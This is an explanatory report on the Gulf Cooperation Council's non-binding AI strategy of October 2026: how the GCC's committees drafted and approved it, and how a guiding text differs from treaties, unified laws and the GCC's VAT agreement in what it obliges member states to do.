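# The Gulf Cooperation Council's artificial intelligence strategy of October 2026

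## The Gulf Cooperation Council and its digital government committees

On 29 October 2026, the Ministerial Committee for Digital Government of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) approved a regional strategy for artificial intelligence (AI) at its tenth meeting, in Bahrain. According to Akhbar Al Khaleej's *خلال ترؤسه الاجتماع العاشر للجنة الوزارية للحكومة الرقمية بدول مجلس التعاون* (2026), the Bahraini official who chaired the meeting called the strategy "guiding", which means that it offers member states direction but does not bind them.

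The GCC is an organisation of six Arab states, with headquarters in Riyadh: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Their heads of state signed its founding treaty, *The Charter* of the GCC, in Abu Dhabi on 25 May 1981. One of the aims in Article 4 is to "formulate similar regulations" in fields such as finance, customs and education. The Charter does not mention digital government, so the GCC's work on it rests on these general aims, and committees not named in the Charter do that work.

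### The organs of the GCC and their votes

The Charter establishes three main organs: the Supreme Council, the Ministerial Council and the General Secretariat. The Supreme Council, the highest of the three, consists of the six heads of state, sets the organisation's general policy and meets in ordinary session once a year. In 1998 the leaders added a consultative meeting between summits, according to the GCC's outline of the three organs.

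Each state has one vote in the Supreme Council. Procedural matters need a majority, while substantive matters need the agreement of every state that takes part in the vote. The Middle East Institute's *Gulf Cooperation Council Backgrounder* (2026) gives the same reading. Since two-thirds of the members make a quorum, four states can in principle take a substantive decision while two stay away, so a state that wants to block a decision has to attend and vote against it.

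Two smaller bodies report to the Supreme Council. One is an advisory body of thirty experts, five from each state, who study whatever the leaders refer to them. In December 2024 the leaders asked this body to prepare unified Gulf policies and legislation on the use of AI, according to The Daily Tribune's *GCC AI Strategy Proposal Heads to Parliament*, so the digital government ministers are not the only group in the GCC working on AI. The other is a commission that the leaders form case by case to settle disputes. It gives them recommendations or an opinion, and they decide how to act.

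The Ministerial Council consists of the foreign ministers. It meets every three months, proposes policies and prepares the summits. It also needs unanimity among the voting states on substantive matters, but the GCC's two English translations of the Arabic Charter differ on whether a majority can pass recommendations, which matters for committee work. The older translation allows majority votes only on procedural matters, while the one now on the GCC website allows them on recommendations too. If the website version is right, the Ministerial Council can pass a recommendation over the objection of one or two states, but the Supreme Council still cannot adopt it as a substantive resolution if any state votes against it there.

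The third organ, the General Secretariat, is the permanent staff, led by a Secretary-General whom the Supreme Council appoints for three years. It prepares studies, agendas and draft resolutions. It also follows up on how member states implement the two councils' decisions, but the Charter gives it no power to compel them to act.

The Charter has only brief provisions on sectoral committees, such as the one that approved the AI strategy. Article 6 lets each main organ establish subsidiary bodies. Article 12 lets the Ministerial Council refer any aspect of cooperation to technical or specialised committees "for study and presentation of appropriate recommendations". No article gives these committees a voting rule or the power to bind member states. A separate founding decision could in principle give a particular committee wider authority, and the Supreme Council could adopt a committee's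 text as its own, but under the Charter alone, approval by digital government ministers does not create an obligation. In an official statement, the GCC credits its ministerial and technical committees with bringing positions closer and coordinating policies and laws, which is consistent with working by agreement.

The Ministerial Council and the Ministerial Committee for Digital Government are easy to confuse. The Council is made up of foreign ministers and is a Charter organ with a general remit. The Committee is a meeting of the ministers who handle digital government in each state, and it ranks below the Council. At the Committee's seventh meeting, in November 2023, for example, Bahrain's Information and eGovernment Authority (iGA, 2023) recorded that the ministers stressed the need to carry out decisions of the Ministerial Council's 153rd session on protecting religious and family values.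 The subject has little to do with computing and was on their agenda because the foreign ministers had put it there.

Bahrain has a third body with a similar name, the Ministerial Committee for Information and Communication Technology, which is purely domestic. Its chairman is the interior minister, General Shaikh Rashid bin Abdullah Al Khalifa, which is why a police chief, Lieutenant General Tariq Hassan Al Hassan, presided over the October 2026 meeting on his behalf. Other states send ministers with different portfolios. Qatar, for example, sent a delegation under its communications minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai (Gulf Times, *Qatar Participates in 10th meeting of GCC Ministerial Committee for digital government*, 2026).

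### The digital government bodies since 2008

Mohammed Ali Al Qaed, the chief executive of iGA, traces the digital government bodies to a Bahraini initiative of 2008. He says in Akhbar Al Khaleej's *جائزة الحكومة الرقمية الخليجية تجسد مسيرة تعاون مشترك انطلقت فكرتها من البحرين* (2026) that Bahrain proposed a permanent committee under the General Secretariat, made up of the heads of the six states' digital government programmes. Bahrain also proposed a Gulf forum and an award for good government projects, by his account.

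Al Qaed is describing his own country's initiative eighteen years later, and he has been close to it throughout. He already headed Bahrain's eGovernment Authority when TradeArabia's *eGA awards to be presented on May 25* (2009) reported a Bahraini proposal to use national competitions as the first round of a GCC-wide award. The forum and the award soon followed. Srinivasan's *Three day GCC e-Governance meeting begins today* (2010) described the first GCC e-government conference, held in Muscat in December 2009, where more than six dozen entries competed in five categories. These older reports support two parts of Al Qaed's account, but his word is the main evidence for the origin of the committee itself.

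The committee he describes matches today's Executive Committee, where the heads of the national digital government agencies meet. It had reached its eleventh meeting by January 2013. The Saudi Ministry of Finance's *KSA participates in the eleventh meeting of the GCC e-government executive committee* (2013) expressed hope of moving from "agreements and meetings" to action.

The ministers sit above the agency heads. At their fourth meeting, in Doha in March 2015, they launched a joint portal for government services, according to The Peninsula's *Joint e-govt portal for GCC launched* (2015). At their fifth, in Bahrain two years later, they launched a shared system for tracking suspicious web addresses, according to Qatar's Ministry of Transport's *HE the Minister Heads Qatar Delegation to 5th GCC eGovernment Ministerial Committee* (2017). The ministers meet irregularly. They held their sixth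 meeting in July 2020, their seventh in November 2023 and their eighth in October 2024. The Executive Committee has met about once a year since 2021.

The working groups form the lowest level. A group on AI came fairly late: in June 2021 the Executive Committee was still discussing a proposal to create one, according to Ajel News' *Saudi Arabia takes part in 23rd GCC e-Government Executive Committee Meeting* (2021). Three years later it was at work. MCIT's *Qatar Hosts the 26th Meeting of the GCC e-Government Executive Committee Meeting* (2024), from Qatar's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), names four groups:

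- Joint Electronic Services
- Unified Software Procurement
- Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies
- Digital Trust Services, whose work includes the digital certificates that secure government transactions

The AI group held its sixth meeting on 24 April 2025.

The division of responsibilities between these bodies is not always clear, and reports of it conflict. According to iGA's account of the November 2023 meeting, the ministers approved transferring the digital trust group's responsibilities to a new ministerial committee for cybersecurity. The Oman Observer instead described a request to move those powers to the Executive Committee. In May 2025 the digital trust group was still reporting to the Executive Committee, according to a statement on Zawya by the UAE's telecommunications and digital government regulator. Either the Oman Observer's account is correct or the transfer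 had not been completed by then.

That May 2025 meeting, the Executive Committee's 27th, also produced the change of name from "e-Government" to "Digital Government", though the first reports disagree about it. MEA Tech Watch's *GCC eGovernment Executive Committee Advances Regional Digital Transformation at 27th Meeting* (2025) reports that the committee approved a new name for itself, the Digital Government Executive Committee. The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain to Lead Unified GCC AI Strategy Following Key eGovernment Summit* reports that the new name was only proposed and used the words "Digital Transformation". "Digital Government" is now the established name. Kuwait Times' *Kuwait committed to enhancing GCC digital integration* used it in covering the meeting, and a year later iGA's *Kingdom of Bahrain Chairs the 28th Meeting* (2026) used it for both the agency heads and the ministers. The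 numbering of the meetings continued without a break, so the committee that approved the AI strategy is the old e-Government committee under a new name. At the 2025 meeting, the agency heads also agreed to turn the working groups into specialised technical committees. "Working group" is still the clearer term here because there are already so many committees.

The chair moves with the GCC presidency, which rotates each year in the Arabic alphabetical order of the states' names: the UAE, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Oman, Qatar, Kuwait. The digital government meetings have followed this order closely. Bahrain chaired the Executive Committee in 2021 (iGA, *Bahrain's Pandemic Response and Cloud-First Policy Highlighted*, 2021) and Saudi Arabia did so in 2022 (MCIT, *Qatar Participates in 24th GCC e-Government Executive Committee Meeting*, 2022). Oman chaired the ministers in 2023, Qatar hosted both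 levels in 2024 and Kuwait hosted the agency heads in 2025. The UAE was next in the order, but Bahrain took the presidency for 2026 and so chaired the meeting that approved the strategy, whose drafting it had led. The Charter gives the presiding state no additional vote in either council. The chair's practical advantage in the digital government committees seems to be a say in scheduling, since the ministers left the Secretariat and the presiding state to set the date and place of their 2024 meeting.

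### How a proposal reaches the ministers

When a member state wants the other five to adopt a text, its digital government agency brings the draft to the working group on that subject. The draft is presumably easiest to change at this stage, since no minister has yet endorsed it, but very little about these discussions becomes public.

The draft then goes to the Executive Committee. The agency heads can approve it and send it up to the ministers, as they did with the common guide to AI ethics that Bahrain had prepared, according to iGA's *Bahrain Reviews Guiding Strategy at 25th GCC eGovernment Executive Committee Meeting* (2023). They can also ask for more work, as they did in May 2025, when Bahrain presented a report on software licences and the committee recommended further negotiations with the suppliers. Some proposals may wait at this stage. The agency heads were discussing AI for public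 services, climate prediction and disaster management in November 2023, but sent Omani proposals on those subjects to the ministers only in May 2025. If these were the same proposals, they spent eighteen months with the committee.

The ministers then receive the minutes of the Executive Committee and its working groups, along with the texts that need approval. iGA announced the agency heads' approval of the ethics guide on 1 November 2023 and the ministers' approval on 9 November. The eight days between the announcements left little time for redrafting, which suggests that on a text of this kind the agency heads make the real decision and the ministers confirm it. This is only one case, however, and official accounts of the meetings mostly list what the ministers approved, so they show little about what failed.

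The Charter has no voting rule for the committee. If the ministers follow the practice of the two councils above them, a single state could stop a text at this stage with a firm objection. But a state that dislikes a text has little reason to object if it will not have to apply it, since it can agree in the meeting and ignore the text at home.

A text can also go up to the foreign ministers and the heads of state, who may adopt it, change it or take no action. Even then, it may return to the member states. In December 2025, for example, the Supreme Council welcomed Bahrain's programme for its presidency and, according to the GCC's text of the decision, directed the Ministerial Council to refer the programme to the member states for study under their own regulatory procedures.

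The last step therefore happens at the national level, and it can take longer than all the others. Bahrain, which had written the ethics guide, adopted it in July 2025, twenty months after the ministers had approved it, according to iGA's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025). The Secretariat reports to the ministers on what has happened to their decisions, but only when they meet. They took up its report on the decisions of July 2020 in November 2023.

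## How the strategy was drafted and approved

The AI strategy took about eighteen months to go from a working group to the ministers. Bahrain proposed it in April 2025. A month later, the heads of the digital government agencies approved the project and assigned the drafting to Bahrain. The ministers met in Manama in October 2026. Most public information about those months comes from short official meeting notices, which tend to list delegations and subjects and only occasionally mention a decision.

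### Bahrain's proposal and its mandate

Bahrain had drafted common texts for the six states before. It led the drafting of the GCC's guiding strategy for e-government, which covers 2024 to 2030 and replaced one from 2014. According to iGA, the launch of that strategy was on the ministers' agenda in October 2024. A year earlier, the ministers had approved Bahrain's guide to AI ethics. Other states draft for the group too. Qatar, for example, prepared the common framework on digital access that the ministers approved at the October 2024 meeting.

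The AI strategy is first mentioned in connection with the sixth meeting of the AI working group. Bahrain presented its initiative at a follow-up meeting linked to that one, according to The Daily Tribune's summary of a reply that Bahrain's Interior Ministry later gave to parliament through iGA. The newspaper gives a single date, 24 April 2025, which could refer to either meeting. The summary does not include the reactions of the other five states.

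The proposal reached the agency heads about a month later, when the Executive Committee held its 27th meeting in Kuwait. Times of Oman's *Oman participates in GCC E-Government Executive Committee meeting* (2025) dates the meeting to Monday 26 May, and Kuwait Times, using a report from Kuwait's news agency, also gives Monday. MCIT's *Qatar Participates in the Meeting of the GCC E-Government Executive Committee* (2025) gives Tuesday 27 May, probably because the ministry published its notice a day late.

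The committee approved the project at that meeting and put Bahrain in charge of it. The agency heads were agreeing only that a strategy should exist, which is much easier than agreeing on a text, and this may be why it took them only a month. The Bahraini and Kuwaiti reports both include the decision, while the notice from Qatar's MCIT lists regional AI initiatives among the topics but does not mention a strategy. The omission does not indicate Qatari disagreement, since each state's notice is mainly about its own delegation and Bahrain had the most to announce.

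No single report describes Bahrain's mandate in full. The Daily Tribune places the project under the GCC's existing e-government framework. This suggests the strategy is mainly about how governments use AI in their own services, since the agencies involved work on those services. A strategy for the whole economy would also have to cover investment, computing power and private developers, and ministries outside this committee handle much of that.

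Najat Ibrahim, the acting head of Kuwait's Central Agency for Information Technology, said that the work would include workshops and discussion groups with sectors in the region that had already succeeded with AI. According to Kuwait Times, her example was the development of AI-driven games, which has little to do with government services. In her account, the workshops were part of developing the strategy, but Bahrain's Daily Tribune reports that workshops and expert dialogues would support its rollout, and mentions them together with the ethics guide. Companies and specialists had a chance to influence the draft if Ibrahim is right, whereas in the Bahraini version they would mostly have heard about a text that officials had already written. The two accounts could also describe different workshops.

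According to the Interior Ministry's reply to parliament, Bahrain was to prepare the strategy document and share its outputs and recommendations with the member states, which would then adopt the strategy and agree on a joint plan for carrying it out. The reports of October 2026 cover only the strategy, not the joint plan.

### The objection from Bahrain's Transport Ministry

The reply was to a proposal by three members of Bahrain's parliament, Khaled Buanaq, Ahmed Al Salloom and Hisham Al Awadhi, that the government coordinate with the other GCC states on a unified AI strategy. The Daily Tribune's preview of the debate is undated, but it must be later than the Kuwait meeting of May 2025, because the Interior Ministry refers to that meeting's decision as already taken. The government had therefore already begun what the members were proposing.

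Their version was broader than the one the agency heads had approved. They wanted a shared approach that would link education with regulation, allow for innovation and address ethics. They also wanted governments and companies to work together more, and expected a single plan to attract investment and build local skills.

The government's replies were not unanimous. The Ministry of Transportation and Telecommunications said that Arab communications ministers had adopted an Arab AI strategy in Cairo on 23 January 2025, three months before Bahrain made its proposal to the working group. The ministry considered that strategy a ready framework and warned that a separate Gulf strategy could duplicate it. It suggested a specialist working group under the GCC Secretariat to review what the Arab strategy had produced, help implement it in the Gulf and study problems the six states share.

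The Interior Ministry, again through iGA, recommended a comprehensive Gulf strategy. It argued that a common strategy would strengthen cooperation, skills and infrastructure, and that shared policies and standards would support innovation.

Part of this disagreement may come from where each ministry does its regional work. The Arab strategy came from a council of communications ministers, while iGA represents Bahrain in the GCC's digital government committees and had been assigned to write the Gulf strategy. But the Transport Ministry's objection had some merit, because most of the benefits in the Interior Ministry's reply, such as better skills and more cooperation, could come just as well from the Arab strategy. The argument for a separate text is stronger where the six states already work jointly. They share an e-government network, and in 2025 the agency heads were negotiating together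 with software suppliers. Rules for using AI in systems like these would be of little interest to most other Arab governments, so an Arab strategy is unlikely to contain them. To judge the objection, one would mainly need to know whether the Gulf strategy does.

The Transport Ministry's alternative was also closer to the existing arrangement than it sounds, because the GCC already had a working group on AI, which the Education Ministry mentioned in its reply. Under the Transport Ministry's suggestion, a group like this would have applied the Arab strategy instead of helping to produce a new one, as Bahrain wanted.

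Judging by other replies, few ministries were interested. The ministries of health, of justice, of information affairs, and of industry and commerce each answered that the proposal fell outside their responsibilities, although a strategy for the whole economy would affect their fields. The Nasser Centre for Science and Technology, by contrast, offered to help with the drafting and to bring in Bahraini graduates and specialists.

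Parliament's Legislative and Legal Affairs Committee recommended the proposal, with the support of every member present. The newspaper's preview appeared before the full debate, so it does not give the result. It also does not explain how the strategy would fit with the unified policies and legislation that the heads of state had requested from their advisory body in December 2024. The Education Ministry mentioned that request, but no ministry in the newspaper's summary explained who would reconcile the two.

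### From the ninth ministerial meeting to the tenth

The ministers next met in Kuwait on 8 October 2025, for their ninth meeting. They also had a meeting of the GCC committee of ministers for communications and postal services that day. Said Hamoud Al Maawali, Oman's minister of transport, communications and information technology, led his country's delegation at both, according to Oman News Agency's *Oman Participates in GCC Ministerial Meetings on Communications, Postal Services, Digital Government* (2025).

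At the digital government meeting, the ministers reviewed recent developments in digital transformation, AI and innovation in public services, according to The Peninsula. Bahrain had held its mandate for only four and a half months by then and had workshops to organise, so finishing a strategy in that time would have been surprisingly quick.

The meeting was also the ministers' first chance to decide on Oman's proposals for an AI framework for public services and for the use of AI in climate forecasting and disaster management. In May the agency heads had approved Bahrain's project but referred Oman's proposals to the ministers for final approval, probably because Bahrain was asking for permission to write a document, while Oman was asking the other states to adopt particular uses of AI.

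It is unclear what the ministers did with the Omani proposals. Oman's minister attended the October 2025 meeting and would have been an obvious advocate for them if they reached the agenda. Bahrain may later have worked them into the strategy. A framework for AI in public services would fit easily into a strategy that belongs to the e-government programme, although climate forecasting would fit less well. Alternatively, the ministers may have approved the proposals without publicity or postponed them. In October 2026, neither proposal appeared among the subjects that Gulf Times listed for the tenth meeting.

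The agency heads met again in May 2026, this time online. Mohammed Ali Al Qaed, the head of iGA, chaired the meeting. His agency was drafting the strategy, and the committee he chaired would normally examine the draft.

The agenda in iGA's *Kingdom of Bahrain Chairs the 28th Meeting of the GCC Digital Government* (2026) oddly does not mention the strategy, even though iGA was writing it. The notice covers the GCC's digital government award, Bahrain's MyGov app and preparations for the tenth ministerial meeting. Its only agenda item specifically on AI is the outcome of a workshop on the first report on implementing UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. The notice does not connect that workshop to the ones planned for the strategy. The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Chairs GCC Executive Committee Meeting on Digital Government* gives the same agenda, but it is a report from Bahrain's state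 news agency, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

The agency heads may have discussed the strategy at this meeting while preparing for the ministers' meeting. If they didn't, but followed the usual route, they must have cleared the draft later, at another meeting or by correspondence. They had time for either, because the ministers met more than five months later, compared with eight days for the ethics guide. The longer gap would also have given the other five governments more of a chance to comment, if they had a draft.

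### The tenth ministerial meeting

The delegations were in Manama by 28 October 2026, the day before the meeting. That morning Shaikh Khalid bin Abdullah Al Khalifa, a Bahraini deputy prime minister, received their heads together with the GCC's Secretary-General, Jasem Mohamed Albudaiwi. The delegations to a meeting of Gulf information ministers also attended. According to Akhbar Al Khaleej, Shaikh Khalid stressed the importance of exchanging expertise and coordinating the Gulf states' digital policies.

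The Secretary-General and Bahrain's interior minister also attended the ceremony for the digital government award that day. The six states had submitted 97 entries. The award began with five criteria and now also considers how well a project uses AI, Al Qaed explained in Akhbar Al Khaleej. The interior minister argued in his speech that joint work and rapid coordination had become unavoidable now that technology and AI cross borders, the newspaper reported. He called for Gulf governments to move from digital transformation to digital integration, meaning that each state has modernised its own services and should now connect them to the others'.

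The next day, however, he left his police chief, Tariq Al Hassan, to chair the ministerial meeting. Saudi Arabia's delegation was also led by a stand-in, Ahmed Alsuwaiyan, the governor of its Digital Government Authority, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Yaum. Qatar sent its communications minister. Such a mixture is fairly common in a committee of this kind, and Akhbar Al Khaleej describes those present as ministers and senior officials. Officials below the rank of minister therefore spoke for at least two of the six states, including the one that had written the strategy.

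Most of Al Hassan's speech was about public services. He wanted the states to go beyond technical links between their systems and offer connected services, and he wanted governments to anticipate what people need before they apply for it. He also spoke of using AI to improve services and strengthen cybersecurity. He said that AI was both an opportunity and a challenge for governments and that its use required frameworks and ethics. He then expressed pride in the approval of Bahrain's 2023 ethics guide and of the guiding Gulf strategy.

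This remark is the main evidence for the approval, but it is weaker than a list of decisions would be. Al Hassan was praising Bahrain's record, and the other text he named had gone to the ministers three years earlier. Taken alone, his words are also consistent with the ministers having approved the strategy before they came to Manama, either in October 2025 or by correspondence.

Approval at the tenth meeting is still most likely. October 2025 would have been very early to approve a text that Bahrain had only just started, and in May 2026 the agency heads were preparing for the tenth meeting. Bahrain also had an incentive to finish during its presidency, when it could announce the result as host. Approval by correspondence is hard to rule out, but Bahrain would probably have publicised it at the time, as it did with the ethics guide.

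The Qatar News Agency's report, which Gulf Times carried on the afternoon of the meeting, does not mention the strategy. According to the report, the ministers followed up on joint projects, exchanged experience and discussed how modern technologies could make government more efficient, and Qatar's minister called for continued coordination. The omission is little reason to doubt the approval, because Qatari reports do not always list decisions. MCIT also left the strategy out in May 2025, when the Bahraini and Kuwaiti reports both recorded the agency heads' approval of the project. Leaving it out does suggest that the strategy was not the main news for the Qatari delegation. In Bahrain, Akhbar Al Khaleej also led with another subject, Al Hassan's comments on Iranian attacks on data centres and internet lines.

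The two reports name no other new decision from the meeting. There may well have been some that went unreported.

### The reported contents and the steps since

The text of the strategy does not appear to be public. This account of it relies on the chair's description and on what Bahrain was asked to write or wanted to write.

| Subject | The approved strategy, as reported | The mandate and Bahrain's stated aims |
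|---|---|---|
| Status | A "guiding" Gulf strategy | A "unified" strategy for member states to adopt |
| Setting | Approval credited alongside the ethics guide | A project under the GCC's e-government framework |
| Themes | No details | Cooperation, skills, infrastructure, innovation, shared policies and standards |
| Implementation | No details | A joint plan, with workshops and expert dialogues |
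| Period, budget and targets | No details | No details |

The themes in the right-hand column come from the Interior Ministry's argument for having a strategy. They are a reasonable guess at the strategy's chapter headings, but its contents may differ because a draft can change a good deal after five other governments have read it.

The change from "unified" to "guiding" could mean that Bahrain set out to write a common policy and the other states would accept only advice, but it would take an early draft, or an account from someone in the working group, to show this. The two words are compatible, since six states can share a text that none of them has to follow. The project also belonged from the start to an e-government programme whose own strategy was a guiding one. The notices are also inconsistent about titles. In English, iGA calls the e-government strategy for 2024 to 2030 a "Guidance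 Strategy", while MCIT calls it a "Strategic Framework".

If the AI strategy is meant to work as part of the e-government strategy, it would make sense for both to end in 2030, which would give the states about four years to carry the AI strategy out. This is only an inference from the project's place in that programme, and there is no similar basis for estimating a budget. It is also unclear whether the strategy has measurable targets, such as a number of services using AI or a number of trained officials. Without them, it would be hard to tell later whether the strategy had made a difference.

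It is also unclear whether the foreign ministers or the heads of state have taken up the strategy since October. The heads of state could do so at their next annual summit, due around the end of 2026. Mentioning it in the summit's closing statement would give the strategy more political weight. Bahrain's presidency ends at about the same time, so another state will be chairing the committees when the joint plan is due for discussion.

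In October 2024, the ministers considered setting up a temporary working group to monitor how the states implemented digital accessibility standards, according to MCIT. A similar group for the AI strategy would at least produce regular information about which states were using it. The existing AI working group could also do this if the ministers asked it to.

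## What a guiding strategy obliges a state to do

A guiding strategy creates no legal obligation. The Arabic term, *istirshadiyya*, comes from a verb meaning "to seek guidance" and describes a text that a government may consult when it makes its own policy. Any of the six GCC states can follow the AI strategy, follow part of it or ignore it without breaking a commitment to the other five. A state that has done nothing faces no penalty, but it may have to explain why in the committees, because the General Secretariat reports there on the status of earlier decisions.

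### Treaties, laws and standards

The GCC also produces common texts with more force, though most of them still depend on what each state does at home.

A treaty is an agreement in which states take on obligations to one another. After signing a treaty, a state usually has to ratify it, which means accepting it formally under its own constitution. According to the Euro-Gulf Information Centre (EGIC), signed and published treaties have the force of law in Bahrain, but some also need the approval of both houses of parliament. These include treaties on commerce and treaties that would change Bahraini law or commit the state to spending outside the budget. Article 70 of Kuwait's constitution has a similar list.

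A unified law, such as the GCC Trademarks Law, is a full set of articles on one subject that each member state puts into effect as its own law. In *Oman implements the GCC Trademarks Law*, the law firm Al Tamimi welcomed having the same rules on registration and enforcement in all the member states, but pointed out that a company still cannot protect its trademark in all of them with a single application. Oman had not yet issued the detailed regulations when the firm wrote, so the firm could not tell how the law would work there. Bahrain had to pass its own law in 2018 to approve the GCC's unified law on commercial fraud, according to the register of the country's Legislation and Legal Opinion Commission.

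A model law reads much like a binding law, but no state has to enact it. A legislature can copy it, change it or ignore it. *Harmonization of National Legislation Through Model Laws* counts the United Nations trade law commission's model law on commercial arbitration as a success in the Arab region. A guiding strategy is equally optional, but it normally consists of aims and projects, so a parliament could not pass it as it stands and a judge would find little in it to apply.

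A technical standard is much narrower. It is a specification exact enough to check a product against, such as the format in which two government databases exchange records. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The AI strategy may recommend some standards, and these could be among its more useful parts, because nobody can test a ministry's chatbot against a general aim like the responsible use of AI.

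### "Guiding" and "unified"

English reports have called the AI strategy both "guiding" and "unified" from the beginning. When the agency heads approved the project in May 2025, the UAE's telecommunications and digital government regulator announced a "Gulf Guiding Strategy" in its statement on Zawya. Kuwait Times, using a report from Kuwait's news agency, wrote of a "unified Gulf strategy" when covering the same decision. The head of the UAE's delegation, Mohammed Al Zarooni, also spoke of "unified strategies" in the UAE statement.

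According to the Emirati statement, the strategy was to be a guiding one even before Bahrain drafted it. It is therefore unlikely that Bahrain set out to write a binding policy and the other states reduced it to advice.

Both words appear in the title of the GCC's common law on disability, so they are not opposites. That law also shows that the wording of individual articles is a poor guide to whether a text is binding. Article 8 commits the state to giving people with disabilities access to free and compulsory education, and Article 14 overrides conflicting provisions in other laws unless they are more generous. On their own, these two articles read like ordinary binding legislation. But under Article 2 the law applies only where it does not conflict with each state's existing laws, which is close to the opposite of Article 14, and Article 13 leaves each state to issue the regulations and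 penalties that would put the law into practice.

Translation probably accounts for some of the variation too. Qatar Tribune's *Intra GCC cooperation will help build a secure digital society says Mannai* uses two different English titles for the e-government strategy.

The strategy does not create one set of rules for the six markets, so a company that sells AI to governments will still need legal advice in each country. The word "unified" could mislead its managers into thinking otherwise.

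### Four questions to ask of a common text

The title of a text that the GCC adopts is an unreliable guide to what it obliges a state to do. It is better to ask whom the text addresses, whether it requires or recommends something, what deadline it sets, and what happens if a state does nothing. The table applies these four questions to the AI strategy, the e-government strategy it belongs to, and the GCC's value added tax (VAT) agreement, which is a treaty.

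| Question | AI strategy (2026) | E-government strategy (2024–2030) | VAT agreement (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it address? | The six governments, probably through their digital government agencies | The six governments, through the same agencies | The six states, whose tax laws then bind businesses |
| Does it require or recommend? | It recommends | It recommends | It requires, once a state has ratified it |
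| By when? | Unknown, possibly 2030 | 2030 for the programme as a whole | Governments planned to start in 2018, but not all did |
| What follows if a state does nothing? | No known penalty | The committees review progress, with no known penalty | No penalty so far |

The answers for the AI strategy are partly inferred, because its text does not appear to be public. The reporting on the October 2026 meeting is consistent with them. The Qatari account in Gulf Times mentions no duty on any state and links Qatar's support for Gulf cooperation to a national plan, the Digital Agenda 2030.

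### The e-government strategy for 2024–2030

The closest precedent for the AI strategy is the e-government strategy launched in October 2024, which Bahrain also drafted. According to iGA, the 2024 strategy updates the "vision, goals, and work plans" of its 2014 predecessor to reflect current trends and future challenges.

The launch announcements don't list the strategy's initiatives, so the best evidence of its contents comes from the drafting. In 2023, the agency heads reviewed the recommendations of two workshops on priorities for e-government. iGA reported that governments had too many apps, and that the workshops recommended having fewer and concentrating on the important ones, using online payments more, and exchanging more experience between the states. At the same meeting, the agency heads discussed joint online services, how to publicise them, and digital inclusion, which means making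 services usable for people who might otherwise be left out.

More is public about the 2014 strategy's initiatives. The strategy went through three phases, with new initiatives each year, according to Bahrain.bh's *International Experiences and Knowledge Transfer*, a government page last updated in September 2024. Besides the award for digital government, Bahrain contributed a model for governing the strategy and another for measuring how far the states had carried it out. Other states proposed a periodic report on achievements, government services through several channels, and better Arabic content online. In 2021, the agency heads also discussed a joint communications plan, according to iGA. These projects were sensible but easy to agree on, since none obviously required a state to change its laws or give up control of its systems.

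The committees do follow up on this work. The agency heads assessed progress on the strategy's initiatives in June 2024 (iGA, 2024), and Oman Observer's *Oman participates in 26th GCC e-government meeting* (2024) mentions a General Secretariat report on the same subject. The agency heads reviewed the initiatives again in May 2025, under the new strategy. The notices of these meetings record only that the reviews took place, not how many initiatives the states had finished or which states were behind.

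iGA credits the 2014 strategy with helping the Gulf states to reach high positions in the United Nations' survey of e-government. This is possible, but the six states had shared that strategy for a decade when the UN published its 2024 survey, and their positions ranged from 6th in the world for Saudi Arabia to 66th for Kuwait. Differences in national effort and spending must explain most of that gap.

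Bahrain.bh also describes Bahrain's digital strategy as "fully aligned" with the GCC's. But Bahrain supplied so many of the common initiatives that some of the alignment may come from the GCC strategy adopting what Bahrain already wanted to do. A similar statement from Kuwait or Qatar would be better evidence that the GCC strategy had influenced a national one.

### The VAT agreement of 2016

Unlike guidance, the VAT agreement is binding. It set a standard rate of 5% and other common rules for VAT, a tax on sales that businesses collect at each stage of production, but each state still had to pass its own law to introduce the tax.

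| State | VAT in force from | Standard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 1 January 2018 | 5%, then 15% from July 2020 |
| UAE | 1 January 2018 | 5% |
| Bahrain | 1 January 2019 | 5%, then 10% from January 2022 |
| Oman | 16 April 2021 | 5% |
| Qatar | Not introduced as of 2025 | None |
| Kuwait | Not introduced as of 2025 | None |

Only two of the six states introduced VAT on time, and two still had none more than eight years after the agreement. The four that introduced it no longer all charge the same rate.

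Public finances explain this pattern better than the agreement's legal form. Saudi Arabia and the UAE acted after the fall in oil prices that began in 2014. Bahrain ratified the agreement by a legislative decree that LLOC dates to 6 October 2018. In the same week, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait agreed to support Bahrain with $10 billion alongside a programme to balance its budget. Kuwait was therefore helping to pay for a programme that included a tax it had not introduced. Oman announced its VAT in 2020, when the pandemic had pushed oil prices down again. Kuwait and Qatar have larger reserves relative to their populations and could afford to wait.

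Legally, a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a state that holds back has not broken it. Each government therefore controls when, and whether, it is bound. In Kuwait, for example, a tax needs a law, and for years the elected parliament was an obstacle. The emir suspended parliament in May 2024 and has since been able to legislate by decree, but Kuwait did not introduce VAT in the next year.

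Kuwait did introduce a different tax. Kuwait Times reports that Law 157 of 2024 implements the GloBE Model Rules, an international template for taxing the profits of large multinational companies at a minimum of 15%. No country has to adopt these rules, but if Kuwait taxes such a company at less than 15%, other countries can collect the difference, so Kuwait would lose revenue by doing nothing. The government thus enacted optional rules from outside the region when it had not yet enacted a GCC agreement that it had helped to negotiate. The test's fourth question, about what follows if a state does nothing, is a much better guide to this outcome than the second, about whether the text is binding.

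The VAT agreement was still useful to the four states that wanted the tax. It gave them a common design, and businesses that trade across the Gulf deal with similar definitions and exemptions in all four. The agreement served partly as a template for these states, and a template is the most one could expect a guiding text to be.

### A Kuwaiti ministry buys a chatbot

Suppose a ministry in Kuwait is about to invite bids for a chatbot to answer questions about residence permits. The AI strategy was approved on 29 October 2026. Kuwaiti government offices were closed the next day, a Friday, so the ministry's procurement staff would have returned to the file on Sunday.

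The strategy is not a treaty, and approval by a GCC committee does not make it part of Kuwaiti law. A Kuwaiti ministry buying a chatbot has to follow the same national rules on tenders, data and security as it did before the meeting in Manama. A losing bidder cannot challenge the result on the ground that the ministry ignored the strategy, and a resident who gets a wrong answer from the chatbot has no new right to complain.

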